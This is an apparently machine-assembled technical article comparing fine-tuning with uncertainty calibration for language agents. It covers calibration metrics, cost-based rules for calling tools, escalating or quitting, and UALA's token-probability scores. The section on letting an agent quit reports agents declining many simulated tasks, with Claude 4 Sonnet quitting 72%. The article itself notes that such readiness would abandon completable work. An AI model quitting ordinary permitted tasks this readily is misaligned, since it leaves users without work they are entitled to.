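# Fine-tuning or Uncertainty Calibration for Language Agents with Little Training Data

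## Language agents, fine-tuning and calibration

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result until it gives an answer. Someone building one for a particular job may have only a few hundred labelled examples, meaning questions with known right answers. They can use these examples to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, in the hope that the agent will get more questions right. Or they can leave the model as it is and use the examples to learn when to doubt its answers, so that only the doubtful ones go to a search tool or a person.

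In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024) compared fine-tuning with uncertainty calibration, using the same 500 questions for each. Their method, UALA, calls a tool only when an answer's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The fine-tuned agent followed FireAct, a 2023 method that trains an agent on records of successful attempts. They concluded that, with little data, using uncertainty improves an agent much more than fine-tuning does, and that a model's stated confidence, the probability it writes down when asked how sure it is, is an unreliable proxy for its uncertainty. Both conclusions come from experiments on models from 2023. Judging them requires defining some terms, especially "calibration", which researchers use for three different activities.

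### One question, answered two ways

The agents in that comparison use ReAct, a prompting format in which the model alternates thought, action and observation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ReAct*. They wrote a handful of worked examples and put them in the prompt of a large model without changing its weights. One of their six examples for factual questions shows how to work out which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women, by finding both start dates and comparing them.

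In the example, the agent's first thought is a plan to look up both magazines and see which began earlier. Its first action is a search for Arthur's Magazine, and the observation is the start of the Wikipedia article, which describes an American literary periodical that ran from 1844 to 1846. The next thought records the year 1844 and the plan to look up First for Women. A second search shows that First for Women began in 1989. The last thought compares the two years, and the last action is to finish with the answer "Arthur's Magazine". A trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations in order.

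Yao and colleagues write the agent's context at step t as c_t, which contains every observation and action so far, and its policy for choosing the next action as π(a_t | c_t). ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A (search for a title, look up a phrase on the page, finish) to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. A thought is an action from L. It does not affect the outside world or return an observation, and only adds to the context the model uses to choose its next action.

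Chain of thought is the same procedure without the tool. The model reasons in writing and then answers. For the magazines, the worked example simply asserts that one started in 1844 and the other in 1989, compares the years and concludes. A person wrote that example, so the dates are right, but on a new question the model has to produce such dates from its weights, and nothing checks them. (The copy of the example that Han and colleagues print has 1889 for 1989 in one place. The conclusion survives, since 1844 is earlier than either.)

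On HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need two Wikipedia articles, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct, an agent with a search tool, did slightly worse than chain of thought. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, ReAct got 27.4% right and chain of thought 29.4%. They then read 50 successes and 50 failures of each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of chain of thought and for none of ReAct's. In 23% of ReAct's failures the search returned nothing useful, and in 47% the model reasoned badly, often getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. The researchers had also deliberately limited the search tool, which returned five sentences of an article, and only if the model had the title right.

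Looking things up removes some errors and adds others, so it matters when an agent does it. Yao and colleagues tried a crude rule for deciding when to search. They sampled 21 chains of thought per question and fell back on ReAct if the most common answer came up in fewer than half of them. This reached 34.2%, but most of the gain came from the voting, since always taking the most common answer, with no search, gave 33.4%.

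Researchers disagree about how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a text game about household chores, performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task rather than on the interleaving of reasoning with action. Even small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, lowered performance. This result concerns planning and may not carry over to looking up facts, but it suggests that an agent without fine-tuning still relies heavily on its few labelled examples. The format has lasted, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same loop.

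### What each option changes

A language model's weights determine the probability it assigns to every possible next piece of text. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories adjusts the weights so that the thoughts and actions in the examples become more probable in the situations where they occurred. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning as ways to adapt a general model. LoRA, a version that uses fewer computing resources, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With or without LoRA, fine-tuning affects every answer the agent gives afterwards, including answers to questions it used to get right.

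What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on what the examples contain. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. With ReAct trajectories, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter one. Models fine-tuned on bare answers or chains of thought did much worse and began to degrade after relatively few training steps. They argue that these models learn to memorise facts, some of them false, while models trained on ReAct trajectories learn how to find facts, a skill that transfers to new questions. This is good evidence for fine-tuning agents, but having 3,000 successful trajectories is different from having 500 questions, many of which the agent will fail. This kind of fine-tuning also requires turning each labelled question into a trajectory first.

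Calibration in UALA does not change the model's weights, so the model gives the same first answer as before. UALA uses the labelled questions to decide what to do with that answer. Accuracy then improves only if the tool or the person answers the doubtful questions more accurately than the model would have alone.

Training can also improve accuracy while making calibration worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its probabilities got worse. The network already classified nearly all its training images correctly, so it could reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. This result is a reason to measure calibration again after fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning harms calibration in language agents, which are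 very different from image classifiers.

### Three things called calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the truth and P̂ the confidence. Uncertainty is roughly the opposite of confidence. Some researchers separate the two, but *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats them as mostly interchangeable, which is adequate for this section.

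**Setting a threshold.** Han and colleagues compute an uncertainty score for answers to a set of labelled questions, the calibration set, and use the results to choose a cut-off above which the agent stops relying on its own answer. The score can be in any units and does not have to be converted to a probability. A threshold can work well even when the model is badly calibrated in the sense defined above.

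Score correction uses labelled examples to convert a model's raw score into a probability that matches how often the model is right. Histogram binning, the simplest method that Guo and colleagues review, sorts the scores into groups and replaces each score with the fraction of right answers in its group. Platt scaling fits two parameters, a and b, in the curve q = σ(az + b), where z is the raw score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter and, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. All of these methods need examples that the model did not train on, and they assume that future questions resemble those examples.

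**Training a model to state true probabilities.** This training changes the model's weights and aims to make its answers right 70% of the time when it writes "70%". Shorinwa and colleagues describe the confidence that language models state by default as generally miscalibrated, citing a model that says it is 100% confident in a false figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. Such training is both fine-tuning and calibration, so it is not always necessary to choose between the two.

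Setting a threshold requires estimating one number and Platt scaling requires two, so a few hundred examples may be enough for either. Retraining a model's weights to express confidence requires estimating many more parameters, and whether a few hundred examples are enough for that has to be tested.

### Measuring confidence on ten answers

Three measures are common in this field, and they can give very different results for the same answers. The table lists ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, with a confidence value for each answer from three invented scores.

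| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | right | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
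| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.250 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size: Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, where B_m is a group and n is the total number of answers. Score A's ten answers form three groups. Three of the four answers at 0.9 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The two answers at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 0.10, and the four at 0.3 have an accuracy of 0.25 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10.

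The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For Score A, each right answer at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The ten squared differences add up to 2.12, so the mean is 0.212.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. In Score A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 7, which gives (15 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.74. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and depends only on the order of the confidence values.

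Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated because the wrong answers still have a confidence of 0.8. It is ideal for an agent that needs to know when to search, because a threshold of 0.85 sends exactly the five wrong answers to the tool. The same score is dangerous for a person who reads "80% sure" and acts on it. Score C is always 0.5 and half the answers are right, so its ECE is zero, but it is useless for choosing which answers to check. A model that got 29% of its questions right and stated 29% confidence for each would also have an ECE of zero. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, and here it is better for Score C than for Score B.

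The difference matters because miscalibration is much easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Histogram binning would turn Score B's 0.9 into 1 and its 0.8 into 0, which would make it perfect on these ten answers. No such correction can help Score C, because it gives every answer the same value. Score A lies in between. Binning replaces its values with 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, which reduces ECE to zero, but the Brier score only falls from 0.212 to 0.200 and AUROC stays at 0.74. These figures overstate the benefit of binning because the correction and the test use the same ten answers. ECE also depends on the grouping. With all ten answers in a single group, Score B's ECE would be 0.35 instead of 0.45, so figures from papers that group differently are hard to compare.

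### The test questions and how researchers score them

Han and colleagues use three sets of questions: HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* with crowd workers. It has about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and most of the questions require facts from more than one article. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them, such as whether the anchors on the Brazilian network Rede Globo speak Chinese. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing would correctly answer about half of StrategyQA and a quarter of MMLU, but almost none of HotpotQA, where most answers are names, dates or phrases. *KGCaRe* (2026) still uses HotpotQA, testing on a sample of 500 questions, only 25 of which are yes-or-no.

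The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. This is harmless on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but not on HotpotQA, where 28% of the chain-of-thought failures and 29% of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues read were right answers in the wrong form. One model answered "Psych" to a question about a television series and was marked wrong because the reference answer was a whole sentence about the show.

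This affects calibration as much as accuracy. If 28% of chain of thought's failures were actually correct, its accuracy on HotpotQA would be about 49% instead of 29% (a rough estimate based on 50 failures). A model that stated 49% confidence in every answer would then be well calibrated to its true accuracy, but scoring by exact match would give it an ECE of about 0.20 and make it look badly overconfident.

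## How an agent should use its uncertainty to decide

An agent with a draft answer can give it, check it with a tool, or pass the question to a person. The best choice depends on how likely each option is to produce a right answer, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time or money help would take.

### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs L points. The agent's own answer is right with probability p. If it calls a tool, its final answer is right with probability q, and the call costs c. A person is always right but costs h. The expected scores are:

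- answering: p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L
- calling the tool: q(1 + L) − L − c
- asking the person: 1 − h

Using the tool is better than answering directly when q(1 + L) − L − c is greater than p(1 + L) − L, which simplifies to p < q − c/(1 + L). Asking the person is better than answering directly when p < 1 − h/(1 + L). The factor 1 + L appears because replacing a wrong answer with a right one avoids the loss of L and gains one point.

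With L = 4 and h = 1, the agent should ask the person whenever p is below 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Asking always scores 0. Answering scores an average of 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 if the agent is right 90% of the time, and −1.0 if it is right 60% of the time. Suppose the agent also has a tool that leads to a right answer 90% of the time, and each call subtracts 0.25 from the score. Calling the tool then scores 0.25 on average, which is better than asking, so the agent should call it whenever p is below 0.85. If the tool led to a right answer only 80% of the time, calling it would score −0.25 on average, and the agent should ask the person instead.

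DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the threshold for asking a person in *Act or Escalate?*, using different notation. A right action has a loss of 0, a wrong one c_w and human review c_ℓ, so the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. Setting c_w = 1 + L and c_ℓ = h gives the formula above. They prove that this threshold has a lower expected loss than any other if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. Real people also make mistakes, and the tool formula then applies, with the person's accuracy as q.

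### What overconfidence costs

If an agent states 0.9 confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, it answers because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold. It expects +0.5 per question but averages −1.0, while asking for help would have earned 0. Underconfidence also lowers the agent's payoff. An agent that states 0.7 but is right 90% of the time asks for help and earns 0, when answering would have averaged +0.5. Miscalibration doesn't affect the payoff when the stated confidence and the actual accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. An agent that states 0.99 and is right 90% of the time still makes the best choice by answering.

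DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. If an agent overstates every probability by 0.3, it answers whenever its true probability is above 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent would lose an average of 0.225 points per question from this bias, but only 0.025 from a bias of 0.1. The loss grows with the square of the bias in this example, because a larger bias makes the agent answer more questions, and the added questions are the ones it is least likely to get right. Correcting a large bias therefore helps much more than refining a score that is already nearly right.

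### When a ranking is enough

An agent can often apply the rule without knowing p. If the costs are fixed and future questions resemble the labelled ones used to fit the threshold, the agent only needs a score that ranks its answers well. Score B in the table of ten invented answers was poorly calibrated but ranked the answers well enough for this purpose.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that relies only on the ranking of its uncertainty scores. A small model chooses each action, and a larger, more expensive model takes over a step when the small one is too uncertain. The uncertainty score that worked best is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the proposed action, which is high when the small model assigned its own words low probability. The researchers never convert this score into a probability that the action is right. They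 ran the small model on 100 calibration episodes and chose the threshold that would hand over about five steps per episode.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 79.0% of 400 tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one. The large model alone completed 79.3%. Using both models cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for the large model alone. Across the ALFWorld experiments, the large model took only about 15% of the steps.

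However, handing over steps at random worked nearly as well, reaching 76.0% at a cost of $13.84. The three-point difference is about the size of the statistical error in each figure. In MiniGrid, a maze with a locked door, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 85.5% of episodes alone, 93.0% when GPT-5.2 took over random steps and 95.0% when it took over uncertain ones. Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random deferral for every pair of models, so ranking steps by uncertainty probably does help, but most of the improvement in MiniGrid came from giving some steps to a better model, regardless of which steps. A small advantage is not surprising, because the uncertainty score's AUROC was only 0.68 on steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as correct or incorrect.

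### When the agent needs true probabilities

If L rises from 4 to 9 and h stays at 1, the threshold for asking a person rises from 0.8 to 0.9. An agent with calibrated probabilities can apply the new threshold immediately. With an uncalibrated score, someone has to go back to the labelled examples to find which score corresponds to being right 90% of the time, which amounts to calibrating it. The agent also needs calibrated probabilities to compare its own reliability with that of several tools or people, because p and q must be on the same scale.

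The same problem arises when a model learns the decision through fine-tuning. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models in two ways. Some learned to output either an answer or a tool call. Their threshold is built into the training examples, so they must be retrained if the tool's price changes. Others learned to output an answer with a confidence score. Their threshold can be changed at any time, but they take longer to run.

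*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied a case where the penalty for retrieval changes with every question. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could retrieve a text before answering. Without retrieval, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. Retrieval reduced the value of a right answer to γ, which was drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question. The model should retrieve when γ times its accuracy with retrieval is at least its accuracy without it, so no single confidence threshold is right for every γ.

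The model's stated confidence was initially useless for this comparison, with an ECE of 0.618. The researchers corrected it with isotonic regression, which maps each stated value to a more accurate one without reversing the order of any two values. This lowered ECE to 0.029 and put the confidence on the scale that the rule requires. Always retrieving gave 57.8% accuracy, so the threshold never exceeds about 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38. Under this rule, a model that stated 80% confidence for nearly every question would almost never retrieve.

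With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model earned 0.293 points per question. It earned 0.283 when it decided without the corrected confidence, 0.226 when it never retrieved and 0.213 when it always did. The 0.010 gain from the corrected confidence is small and may be partly chance. A rule that used only the average accuracies would retrieve whenever γ exceeded 0.226/0.578 = 0.39, and would earn roughly 0.26, estimated from the reported averages. Judging each question separately seems to add a few hundredths of a point in this experiment, and the model could get much of that gain without the corrected confidence.

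Ding and colleagues also tested the arithmetic on its own with a simple game. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the player can guess immediately or accept a penalty to check a box first. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of 100 games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. No player could follow the strategy reliably without knowing the probabilities, so the comparison mainly shows that the model can use them. It needed its reasoning mode to do so, since the rate was only 20% with reasoning switched off, even when the prompt gave the probabilities.

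In a third task, an agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, produced an agent that always tested the format before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. An agent trained with estimated probabilities for each format changed its behaviour as the penalties changed, but its reward was only slightly higher (0.268 against 0.259).

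### Why doubt alone is not a reason to call a tool

Whether to call a tool depends on q − p, so a low p alone doesn't justify a call. Suppose L = 4, c = 0.25, and the agent has a 40% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. The first asks for an obscure date that an encyclopedia gives. A search raises the chance to 95%, so the call gains (0.95 − 0.40) × 5 − 0.25 = 2.5 points. The second depends on an inference that searching doesn't help the agent make, so the chance stays at 40% and the call loses 0.25 points. If the search results mislead the agent and lower its chance to 30%, the call loses 0.75 points. A call can also be worthwhile when the agent is already fairly confident, since going from 85% to 99% gains 0.45 points.

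Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, express this as the "intervention advantage", a quantity they take from earlier research. It is the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of continuing, given everything that has happened so far:

A_i(h_t) = E[U | do(i), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

Here, i is the intervention, h_t is the history up to step t, and U is the utility. For the tool in the example, the advantage is (q − p)(1 + L) − c. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval can supply facts the model lacks but can also add irrelevant, insufficient or conflicting evidence.

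Two actions can also have the same risk of failure but need different treatment. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. The decision rule represents this difference with L, the loss from a mistake. If the agent loses 1 point by asking a person, it should ask when its probability of success is below 0.33 if a mistake loses 0.5 points, and below 0.99 if a mistake loses 99. An agent therefore needs different thresholds for different actions, even if its probabilities are perfect.

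Estimating q takes care because the questions an agent doubts are often difficult for the tool as well. A search tool that is 95% accurate over all questions may do much worse on the ones the agent passes to it. For this reason, Lin and colleagues' method sets the thresholds for answering and retrieving together. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples should therefore run the tool on them as well as the agent, and measure the tool's accuracy on those where the agent was in doubt.

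### Whether agents call tools too often

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines tool overuse as calling a tool for a question the model could have answered correctly alone. The overuse rate is the share of all questions for which this happens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was above 50% for Llama-3.1-8B and above 30% for Mistral-7B. Some of these calls led the model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without the tool. Two agent systems built on GPT models also called tools for problems that did not require them, and took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

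The researchers then fine-tuned several models on a dataset of over 3,000 questions, with reasoning examples that explain at each step whether a tool is necessary. They report that the models made 24% fewer tool calls and performed more than 37% better. GPT-4o produced the labels, guided by what language models generally find difficult, such as complex calculations and recent facts. The training therefore teaches a model which kinds of step need a tool rather than where its own knowledge ends.

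This definition of overuse also relies on hindsight. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and a tool that uses few resources would raise it to 95%. Under the decision rule, the model should call the tool when mistakes are serious. But in 60% of such cases the model would have been right anyway, so the call counts as overuse.

Xu and colleagues include a penalty for tool calls in their utility, which is accuracy minus α times the share of questions for which the model calls a tool. Here α is the penalty for one call. This is the decision rule's score with c = α and L = 0, so a wrong answer earns nothing but loses no points. The table shows their results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a penalty of 0.4 per search. The last column is a recalculation for Llama with L = 4. All figures are per 100 questions.

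| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B: right answers | Llama: searches | Llama: utility | Qwen-2.5-7B: utility | Llama: score if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 51.1 | −87.5 |
| Always search | 95.8 | 100 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 39.0 |
| Model decides for itself | 89.5 | 78.0 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 16.3 |
| Search when sampled answers disagree | 87.3 | 45.7 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 18.2 |
| Fine-tuned to decide | 91.1 | 42.3 | 74.2 | 67.1 | 38.6 |
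| Fine-tuned to state confidence | 82.9 | 29.7 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 2.6 |

When wrong answers carry no extra penalty, Llama does worse when it decides for itself whether to search than when it never searches. A threshold on the agreement between several sampled answers raises its utility from 58.3 to 69.0 without changing its weights, and the best fine-tuned version adds another 5.2. For Qwen, fine-tuning adds only 1.2 over the threshold. Most of the benefit in this experiment was therefore available without training. The fine-tuned versions in the table learned from answers that Xu and colleagues had checked for correctness, and the default training set had 10,000 examples, far more than a few hundred.

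If a wrong answer loses 4 points, always searching is the best strategy in the table, narrowly ahead of the model fine-tuned to decide whether to search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the selective strategies, because Xu and colleagues tuned them for L = 0. With L = 4, the threshold would rise from q − 0.4 to q − 0.08, and they would search more often. Still, the comparison shows that we can't judge whether an agent overuses a tool without knowing the penalty for its mistakes.

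### Letting an agent quit

When no tool or person is available to help, the agent can still decline the task. If success earns 1, failure loses L, and declining earns 0, declining is better when the probability of success p is below L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.8 for L = 4 and 0.99 for L = 99, so declining is most useful where actions can do serious harm.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. For example, a user asks the agent to grant Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it is unclear which person the user means. The researchers compared a standard ReAct prompt, one that also mentioned the option to quit, and one that ordered the agent to quit if it could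 not rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, while the explicit order raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit order.

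These tasks favour quitting, because the researchers used a simulator designed to make agents fail. Most models also had helpfulness scores of around 1 or less to begin with, so quitting could not lower them much. An agent that quits as readily on ordinary tasks as Claude 4 Sonnet did here would probably abandon many that it could complete. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how cautious an agent is, but the researchers did not measure p or set a threshold, so it is unclear how close any model came to the best policy.

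### Whether models follow the rule by themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that models apply by default. They asked eight models to predict decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple statistical prediction was in similar cases. Each model then chose to act on its own prediction or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, and above 90% for GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

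They then told two of the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information, in 63.9% with it, and in 78.8% when it could also reason at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of the expected cost raised its score to essentially 100%, even on a type of decision not in the training data. But the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was, so the model only had to learn the arithmetic. Without that statement, the model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

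*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports larger failures. Seven open-weight models could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert, given the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, so a model should consult when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the deduction. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, corrected it with temperature scaling, and compared the model's choices with this rule on 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of accuracy and deduction.

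At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 even if the expert was right, which is worse than answering wrongly on its own. The models still consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. They asked more often when their confidence was lower, but the expert's stated accuracy had little effect. When that accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and there was no penalty for asking, the rule implied an increase in consultation of 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6.

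These seven models have at most about 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off, which the other experiments suggest is a serious handicap. In a wider test of 46 models, including some available only through an online interface, 16 clearly consulted more than half the time at the highest cost, so the problem isn't confined to the original seven.

Fine-tuning on fairly little data helped here too. You et al. used LoRA on three of the models with 800 training questions, each under varying prices and levels of expert accuracy. On new questions, the average loss compared with the rule's choice fell by 59% to 87%. However, the models became less consistent, more often making different choices when consulting had the same expected score.

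A simpler solution is to apply the formula in ordinary code instead of letting the model decide. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with Qwen3-32B as the expert. They kept every answer fixed and changed only how the choice between the model's answer and the expert's was made. Choosing by the formula scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than letting the models choose.

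The formula did just as well when each question's confidence value was replaced with the model's average accuracy on a separate set of questions. The stated confidence in this experiment evidently did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, the corrected confidence was 0.516 on every question. With a constant score, the formula can show whether a model should consult the expert in general, but not which questions need the expert.

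## Measuring uncertainty and setting a threshold from a few hundred examples

UALA determines whether to call a tool by comparing one uncertainty score with one threshold. Han and colleagues estimate the threshold from labelled questions, without accounting for how serious a mistake would be or the resources a tool call uses.

### The procedure

For each question, the agent goes through these steps:

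1. The model answers without tools, either directly or after a chain of thought.
2. A formula gives the answer an uncertainty score, u.
3. If u is no higher than the threshold, the agent gives this answer and stops.
4. Otherwise the model starts again as a ReAct agent with a search tool and produces a second answer.
5. The same formula scores the second answer, and the agent accepts it if u is no higher than the same threshold.
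6. If the second answer is also too uncertain, the agent asks a person.

Han and colleagues use the reference answer to simulate the person's reply and report those results separately. The main version involves no person and keeps the second answer. They also test a "backoff" variant, which returns to the first answer if the search runs out of steps before producing an answer. The first answer follows a chain of thought on HotpotQA but is direct on StrategyQA and MMLU, because direct answers were more accurate there.

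The threshold in step 5 comes entirely from answers given without tools. Han and colleagues reused it to save money and acknowledge that it may not suit answers reached through a search. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) supports this concern. It found that tools that supply evidence made models systematically overconfident, while tools that verify an answer kept their reasoning better grounded. If reading search results lowers a model's uncertainty whether or not the results help, the old threshold will accept too many wrong second answers.

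### Scoring one answer from its token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. UALA's first kind of score uses the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any extra text.

When the answer is one token, such as "yes" or the letter of an option, the uncertainty score is u = |log t|, where t is the token's probability and log is the natural logarithm. A "yes" with probability 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.11, and one with probability 0.6 has 0.51. Because u falls as t rises, a threshold on u is equivalent to a threshold on the probability.

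Longer answers need a way to combine several probabilities. Han and colleagues first apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of the answer's n tokens. A softmax exponentiates each value and divides it by the total, and exponentiating a log-probability just gives back the probability. The result is

zᵢ = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

so the z values always sum to 1, however improbable the tokens were. They then try five formulas. The table applies each to four invented answers, and the last row shows the average score without the softmax.

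| Score | Formula | Two tokens: 0.99, 0.99 | Two tokens: 0.99, 0.10 | Two tokens: 0.10, 0.10 | Five tokens, all 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −log(min zᵢ) | 0.69 | 2.39 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Average | −log(Σ zᵢ / n) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Normalised product | −(Σ log zᵢ) / n | 0.69 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Log-sum | −Σ log zᵢ | 1.39 | 2.48 | 1.39 | 8.05 |
| Entropy | −Σ zᵢ log zᵢ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
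| Average without softmax | −log(Σ tᵢ / n) | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2.30 | 0.01 |

### The answer-length problem

The average score depends only on the number of tokens in the answer, n, so it does not measure uncertainty. Since the z values sum to 1, their average is always 1/n, and the score is always log n. It is 0.69 for any two-token answer and 1.61 for any five-token answer.

Another fault of entropy, which Han and colleagues use for their main HotpotQA results, is that it can make an answer with a doubtful token look more certain than one without. Entropy is highest, at log n, when all n tokens are equally probable, and it falls when one is much less probable than the rest. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.10 therefore gets an uncertainty of 0.31, while an answer with two tokens at 0.99 gets 0.69. None of the five formulas can distinguish two tokens at 0.99 from two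 at 0.10, because the softmax keeps only the tokens' probabilities relative to one another.

The softmax seems to come from a misreading of an earlier method. Han and colleagues credit *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which lists the first four formulas. There, the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary at each position, which is the ordinary step that produces a token's probability. Han and colleagues start from log-probabilities, which already include this step, and apply a second softmax across the tokens of the answer. Their remark that the operation is "not meaningful" for a one-token answer confirms that they apply it this way.

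The published results fit this too. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT with the 0.9-quantile threshold made 406 tool calls using the average score and 403 using the entropy score, with 38.2% accuracy in both cases. If the average score is only a function of length, the entropy score was almost no better than length alone in this experiment.

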